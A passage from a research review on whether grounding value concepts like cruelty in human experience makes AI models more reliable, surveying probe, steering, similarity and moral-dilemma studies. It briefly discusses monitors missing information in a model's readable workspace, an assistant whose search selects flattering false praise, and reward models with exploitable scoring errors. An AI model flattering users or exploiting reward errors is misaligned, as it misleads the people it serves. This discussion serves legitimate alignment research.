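The models therefore have the information, but hardly any of it is in the readable part. More flexible probes didn't change this. A monitor that reads the workspace might find "trip", "laugh" and "cry" but not which child needs comforting. Dawlah and colleagues suggest checking whether natural language autoencoders, which also turn a model's activations into text, lose the information about roles too.

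The 98–99% accuracy in the first row did not carry over to new pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, it got the roles right only 28% of the time, much worse than guessing. They attribute this to the set-up, because it happened with every part of the activations. When the probe was applied at the word for the person instead of at the end of the sentence, its accuracy on a new pair was 59–64% with the full activations and 51–52% with the workspace. These results give some sign of a general representation of "the one who did it", but most of what the probes found seems to be specific to particular pairs.

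The steering results were less certain. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, pushing along a direction for the doctor as the one who acts made the model more likely to name the doctor, and the opposite push made it less likely. But the push changed the difference between sentences where the doctor acted and sentences where someone else did no more than a push for a person who wasn't in the sentence. This could mean that the direction has nothing to do with how the model assigns roles, or that the intervention was too weak. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues tried to swap one person for another in the workspace, which should have had an obvious effect, but it had almost none in any of the three models.

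Removing the ten most active workspace directions at the word for the person lowered the larger Gemma's accuracy at role assignment from 99% to 74%, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model could still recall which people were mentioned. The other two models showed no such specific damage. The larger Gemma was the only one of the three that had been further trained as an assistant, so either that training or its size could explain the difference.

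None of the sentences involved cruelty, and all had simple roles. Teasing is harder to test because the target of a joke can enjoy it, so a test for "cruel" would also have to track who enjoyed what.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A model can contain information that doesn't affect the judgement it seems relevant to. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a clear case in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They compared a small Gemma model that had only been pretrained with a version trained to follow instructions, measuring how much more strongly each favoured "Yes" over "No" as its verdict.

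A probe could distinguish the sympathetic version from the condemning one with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the trained model. But the pretrained model's verdicts were nearly the same for both versions, with an average difference in log-odds of 0.04. In the trained model, the difference was 12.18. On average, the trained model gave "Yes" and "No" about equal probability after the sympathetic version, but "No" was over 100,000 times as likely as "Yes" after the condemning one.

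The reason seems to be that training brought two directions in the model's activations closer together. In the pretrained model, the direction that separates the two tellings was almost at right angles to the direction that separates "Yes" from "No", with a cosine similarity of at most 0.05 at any layer. In the trained model, the similarity reached 0.31. Konrad and colleagues also copied activations from the condemning version into the model while it processed the sympathetic one. Copying at one layer near the middle recovered 89% of the natural difference in verdicts, and copying from the sympathetic version into the condemning one recovered 52%. This is much better evidence than a probe that the model uses this information, because it replaces the activations with ones the model computes for another text.

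The pretrained model may not have been answering the question, since such models only continue text. Cho and colleagues avoided asking pretrained models for ratings for much the same reason. Still, the result fits Berg and Kaiser's finding that a direction for good and bad had almost no influence on a model's choices until later training. It also resembles the result from the property lists, where models had information about emotion that they left out of their answers.

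The trained model does use the information, but this isn't obviously an improvement. The event is the same in both versions, so the model's verdicts depend partly on how somebody tells the story. A sympathetic account may mention motives that matter, but if a model's idea of cruelty depended this much on the telling, a bully could easily mislead it by telling the story first.

Interventions also have limits. A change in judgement after steering shows that the direction can affect that judgement, but the model's activity may never move that far along the direction when it reads ordinary text. If steering changes nothing, the researchers may have steered too weakly, chosen the wrong layer, or tested cases on which the model was already certain, as with the abstract texts in BACH-V. Removing information can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the concept. To limit this, Konrad and colleagues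 replaced parts of the model's activity with their average values instead of zeros.

It is also hard to know beforehand which directions will work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Anthropic describes these updates as preliminary.

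## Whether grounding makes value concepts more reliable

Tying a model's concept of cruelty to pain, fear and humiliation takes a lot of human data. For a developer, this is worth the trouble mainly if the model then makes fewer mistakes about cruelty. Researchers can measure at least four kinds of reliability:

- Learning from few examples: how many labelled cases a system needs before it judges new ones well.
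- Agreement across tasks and wordings: whether its judgement stays the same when the question changes and the case doesn't.
- Holding up under distribution shift: how much its accuracy falls when later cases differ from the ones it learned from.
- Holding up under optimisation: whether the options it scores highest are really good when it searches hard for a high score.

A system's openness to correction can conflict with its resistance to manipulation. A system that revises its idea of cruelty after a single correction learns quickly, but a malicious user could talk it out of the right idea just as quickly.

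### Learning from a few examples

A child who has been laughed at may need only one or two examples to learn "humiliate", because she already groups such events by how they felt. A learner that groups events differently needs examples of each kind of case. Grounding should therefore reduce the number of examples a learner needs if it leads the learner to group events the way value words do.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested part of this argument. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Twenty people rated each action from 0 to 100 on each of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and loyalty. Another 200 people judged how similar pairs of actions were. A simple learning agent then chose actions and received the human ratings, with some noise, as rewards.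 The agent's measure of similarity between actions was fixed, so it had to estimate the value of an untried action from its rewards for similar ones.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the agent has learned that stealing the quarter scores 10 and paying for a coffee scores 90. It then considers refusing to pay a taxi driver. If it weights stealing at 0.8 and paying for the coffee at 0.2, it predicts a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 and avoids the action. If it groups actions by topic and uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it predicts 66 and may well try it.

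With people's similarity judgements, the agent took about 38 immoral actions (those rated below 50) per 1,000 choices while learning, and about 18 per 1,000 when choosing among actions it had never tried. When similarity depended only on the length of the descriptions, the rates were 594 and 438 per 1,000. But when Wynn and colleagues rewarded the agent for choosing long descriptions, the length-based similarities worked better during learning, so people's judgements aren't better for every task.

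They also took similarities from 20 language models. The more these resembled people's, the higher the agent's average morality score on new actions, with a correlation of 0.63. During learning, however, the more human-like agents took slightly more immoral actions, apparently choosing more that were rated just below 50 but far fewer that people rated as terrible. The models differ in many ways besides their similarities, so a more convincing test was to move each model's similarities gradually towards people's, which improved the agent's performance every time.

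This shows that human-like similarities help, but it is weaker evidence that experience does. People probably judge two actions as alike partly because both are wrong, in which case their similarity judgements already contain some information about which actions are wrong. The advantage also nearly disappears in more capable systems. When nine chat models did the task in words, most took fewer than one immoral action on average, and the correlation between human-like similarity and reward was only 0.1. These models seem to have already learned, from text and later training, most of what the simple agent learned from people's judgements.

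Images are a more direct way to add non-text data. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained small language models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned pictures, with about 100,000 to 50 million tokens of caption text. Some models received only the captions, while others received each picture with either its whole caption or one word of the caption at a time.

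With little data, the models trained on pictures paired with single words were better than those trained on captions alone at judging which words are related and at predicting features, such as that apples are edible. By 50 million tokens, the caption-only models had caught up or overtaken them. Adding pictures to whole captions helped little at any data size. Pictures helped most with concrete nouns and made models worse at judging which verbs are related, perhaps because a still picture shows little of an action.

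An earlier study, *Language with Vision* (2022), also found that images improve word embeddings learned from small collections of text. Later work suggests that text and images are hard to combine. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants who could add other kinds of data tended to do worse than those restricted to a small amount of text. The report attributes this to current model designs, which don't use several kinds of input efficiently.

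If other kinds of grounding work like this, they should help most with words that a model has rarely seen. "Cruel" is too common to be one of these, though a word for a newly invented kind of cruelty might be. But seeing a photograph of someone crying is a poor substitute for having cried, so we can't infer from these results how much grounding in feelings would help.

### Learning values from what people do

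A system can also learn values by watching people's choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, it works out which rewards would make someone's behaviour sensible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this goes wrong when the system assumes the person understands the situation in the same way it does.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant, and the observer concludes that she likes fast food.

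Suppose the observer watches Alice three times. Twice the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. The third time both places face the street, and she goes to the bakery. Let's say that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she knows how to reach both, and always goes to the restaurant when she thinks it is the only one she can reach. The chance of all three choices is then:

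| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Chance of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| The bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| The restaurant | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| The restaurant | No | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

Two observers see the same behaviour from her. One assumes she knows about the buildings, compares only the two "yes" rows, and gives the restaurant a probability of 0.081 ÷ 0.09 = 90%. The other starts out thinking all four rows equally likely and gives the bakery a probability of 0.909 ÷ 1.09, or about 83%.

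Rane and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated people in small mazes, some of whom didn't notice the shortcuts. The observer that considered only rewards was confidently wrong about someone who could reach their favourite goal in only one of the three mazes. The observer that also considered what the person had noticed got it right. So did 70 of 100 human participants, compared with 98 or 99 in the easier cases.

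They also give an upper limit on how much reward a system can lose through such a misunderstanding. The limit grows with the size of the misunderstanding and the largest possible reward, and is proportional to γ ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is how much the system values a reward one step later. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A system that plans far ahead could therefore lose much more reward from a small misunderstanding.

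The observer failed because it didn't consider that Alice might not know about the door, and tasting coffee wouldn't have given it that idea. The researchers supplied the possible misunderstandings by hand, which would be much harder outside a maze. The same problem could arise with values. Someone who laughs at a joke may not have noticed whom it humiliates, and a system with a well-grounded concept of humiliation could still conclude that the person enjoys cruelty. Grounding might help indirectly, by giving the system a better idea of what people tend to notice.

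### Agreement across tasks and wordings

A person may rely on the same memories to define "humiliation", give examples of it and say how bad a case is. If experience grounds the concept in this way, the person's answers should be consistent with each other. Answers based on a concept learned from text alone might depend more on how the question is worded.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared people with OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The three tasks were listing each item's features, choosing which of two items was more like a third, and rating pairs for similarity. Suresh and colleagues turned each task's answers into a map of distances between the items, then calculated how much of the variation in one map another map accounted for.

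| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing features and choosing the closer item | 96% | 72% |
| Listing features and rating pairs | 84% | Under 50% |
| Choosing the closer item and rating pairs | 72% | Under 50% |

The human result is especially impressive because the people who listed features were Belgians working in Dutch, while the other participants were Americans working in English. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model's lack of sight, touch and hearing could explain the difference. They also suggest that people have a stable core of meaning, whereas a language model computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text. The results fit either explanation, and the study included no abstract words.

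GPT-3 is also very old by now. The internal representations that Xu and colleagues took from Llama 3 predicted people's similarity judgements, categories and ratings of particular features, though they diverged from people on some visual features. So the internal representations of newer models may have a more stable core. Their answers can still differ between tasks. For example, the models that rated words for emotion much as people do left emotion out of their lists.

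If training on images gave a model's value concepts a common grounding, the model should judge a dilemma the same way in words and in a picture. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, found large differences between the two. They gave six models dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Each dilemma appeared as plain text, as a picture in the style of a video game with the text included, and as the model's own written description of that picture.

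In plain text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when this would save one life for every ten lost, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for every one lost. With pictures, it acted 30–35% of the time whatever the ratio. Another model, LLaVA, acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with pictures. The models could read the text in the pictures, and written descriptions gave much the same results as plain text, so missing information doesn't explain the change. Yang and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't carry over well to images.

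Stronger models may do better. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), since updated with results for newer models, found that images improved the moral judgements of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but worsened those of weaker models. *MM-SCALE* (2026) paired each of 8,444 pictures with several possible actions and recorded whether people had relied on the picture, the text or both. Models often described the scene correctly, however, but did not base their verdicts on it.

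### When the cases or the meanings change

People keep finding new ways to be cruel, such as sending someone a fake video of a dead relative, but the victim's distress is familiar. An AI system whose concept of cruelty is based on that distress should therefore recognise the new case, whereas one whose concept is based on the words usually used to describe cruelty might miss it.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a related idea, that a network copes better with change if its own condition is at stake. Their network sorted pictures of handwritten digits, and its answers could affect its learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts after each example. After every 100 digits or so, it did the following:

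1. It guessed the current digit. A guess of 5 or more gave it the option of a slightly higher learning rate, and a guess below 5 gave it the option of a slightly lower one.
2. It simulated training on its most recent digits, once with the new rate and once with the old one.
3. It switched to the new rate if that made the simulated version more accurate.

Man and colleagues repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a zero might now count as a nine. Without any swaps, their network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one with a fixed learning rate. When two labels were swapped about every 100 digits, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while theirs continued to improve.

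The benefit probably came from the adjustable learning rate rather than from anything like a need. Man and colleagues compared their network with ones whose learning rates stayed fixed or changed at random, but not with standard methods that adjust learning automatically, such as Adam. A program that tried two learning rates and kept the better one might have done just as well. In their published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the network's classification of it, not on its true label. So misclassifying a harmful digit as a helpful one doesn't hurt the network the way eating a poisonous berry by mistake hurts an animal.

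Value concepts often shouldn't adapt to this kind of change, in which the same pictures took on new meanings. A concept of cruelty usually needs to keep its meaning when it is applied to new cases. A network that relearned its labels every 100 examples would soon label cruelty as kindness if enough users did. Yoshida and Man's later simulations of needs were about helping a partner, and didn't test how well a concept keeps its meaning under this kind of change.

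Developers face a more ordinary version of the problem when training a model on one value also changes how it treats other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained separate versions of four open models, each version on a single value, and tested them on scenarios in which two values conflict.

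The score is the share of the possible change that the training achieved. Suppose a model's answers favor honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and training it on another value raises this to 80%. That is a gain of 20 points out of a possible 40, so the score is 0.5. If the rate fell to 30% instead, the loss would be 30 points out of a possible 60, and the score would be −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. They also computed a direction for each value by comparing the model's activations for answers that support it with its activations for answers that oppose it. Similarity between these directions predicted the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89.

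How a model applies a value to particular cases predicts its later behaviour better than the value's definition does. This fits the idea that a good value concept needs ties to more than the other words in a definition. But the cases were themselves text, so the result is clearer evidence for teaching values through examples than for grounding them in experience.

### When a system optimises for the concept

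A small error in a concept may do little harm until a system starts looking for options that score well. As an invented example, suppose an assistant wants to send the kindest possible reply to someone who has shared a weak manuscript. It scores each draft for kindness, and careful people would give the scores in the last column:

| Draft | Assistant's score | Careful people's score |
|---|---|---|
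| Gentle, honest advice | 8 | 8 |
| Blunt criticism | 4 | 4 |
| Lavish false praise | 9 | 3 |

The assistant makes the right choice if it considers only the first two drafts, but a worse one if it also considers the third. The more drafts it considers, the more likely it is to find one that its concept badly overrates.

Grounding could help by providing separate checks. Suppose there are two checks, one of which predicts how the person receiving a reply will feel in a month, and each wrongly approves 1% of bad replies. If their errors are unrelated, only one bad reply in 10,000 will pass both. A search through a million bad replies would still find about 100 that pass. The errors may also be related, since a model might learn both checks from the same text.

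Some experience-linked components would make the assistant's judgment in this example worse. False praise feels good, so an assistant that relied on the writer's immediate pleasure would rate it even higher. Adding information about feelings isn't enough, because the assistant also needs to know which feelings matter and when.

There is little evidence on whether grounding makes value concepts more reliable. Reward models give odd scores to words such as "pathologist", and a system trained to maximise those scores could exploit these errors. Matching a model's internal moral similarities to people's made it less vulnerable to harmful requests that people had disguised with clever wording. But a system that searches for high scores may find different weaknesses.

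Liu and colleagues tested another kind of pressure. They trained a small Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on values with similar activation directions resisted better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity measured from the values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Six similar values may simply reinforce each other during training, and again none of them had a connection to experience beyond text.

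### The case that text is enough

Models trained mostly on text can already identify much of what matters in moral problems. In an earlier test, philosophers listed what a good analysis of each of hundreds of dilemmas should include, and strong models' answers covered only about 60–75% of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) instead gave models the philosophers' own task of writing the list. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

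The smaller models are more informative about grounding. Four of them, with about three to eight billion parameters, covered 81–86% in their lists but only 53–58% in ordinary answers. They had evidently learned many considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Of these, 47 of the models' points and 4 of the philosophers' were about humiliation or shame. This counts against the idea that a system must have felt shame to think of mentioning it.

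The totals slightly overstate how well the models did, because 2,559 of their extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Without that category, the ratio of the models' extra points to the philosophers' falls from about 2.3 to 1.6. The philosophers' lists had more extra points than the models' about effects on careers, reputations and public institutions. Language models judged which points matched. A list can also mention a consideration without giving it the right weight.

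Someone had also already noticed the moral problem in each dilemma and written down the main facts. People born without pain likewise did well with written descriptions of injuries but had more trouble with silent film clips. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write good lists and still fail in messier situations where it has to identify what matters on its own.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers asked each model for the same number of verdicts and compared the shares that were "acceptable". The models' shares were close to people's when people largely agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' shares differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on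 average. If 55% of people found something acceptable, a model might say so 89% of the time.

That is a large gap, since always giving the same verdict would produce a difference of only about 0.5 on an evenly divided case. The models also cited a narrower range of values than people did. Their ten most common values made up 82% of their mentions, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. "Autonomy" alone made up 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

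This doesn't show that the models lack experience, because a single person with plenty of experience would also tend to give the same verdict each time and wouldn't reproduce the disagreements of 32 strangers. When Russo and colleagues added the values people often raise on the topic to the prompt, the models' match with people's verdicts improved by 64%. The models could use a wider range of values when prompted, so at least part of the gap came from how they used what they had already learned.

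### Separating grounding from size, data and later training

Many comparisons that seem to test the effect of grounding also vary other factors. For instance, models trained on images match some human ratings better than older text-only models do, but they usually also differ in size and training text.

Model size has no consistent effect on reliability. In the dilemmas with pictures, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was more consistent across formats than one with 8 billion. But *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested whether models would change their moral judgements when writing was added to pictures, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 88% of its judgements while a 3-billion-parameter one changed 71%. Liu and colleagues found that four base models from two developers, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, arranged the 66 values very similarly (average correlation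 0.84). The models probably learned this arrangement from similar text.

The choice of data makes Wynn and colleagues' result especially hard to interpret. Their agent did better with human judgements than with description lengths, but perhaps any sensible human judgements would have helped, whether or not they came from experience. Zhuang and colleagues controlled most carefully for the amount of text and the design of the network, but they used small models and mostly concrete words.

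Later training can change how reliable value concepts are without changing their grounding. It may further entangle moral goodness with other kinds of good. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Such a model may understand distress well but have learned to relieve it by agreeing with people.

No study appears to have compared grounded and ungrounded learning of values in large models that are otherwise equal. Such a study could give several copies of one model the same text and later training. One group of copies would also learn from people's ratings of pain, fear, shame and other components linked to experience. A second would learn from the same number of human ratings of something unrelated, such as how formal or complex a passage is, and a third would get extra text instead. The researchers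 would then test all the groups on new kinds of cruelty, on the same cases in different formats, and on replies that a search had selected for high kindness scores. The group with unrelated ratings, like Fernandino and Conant's control, would show whether any benefit came from the link to experience or just from more human data.
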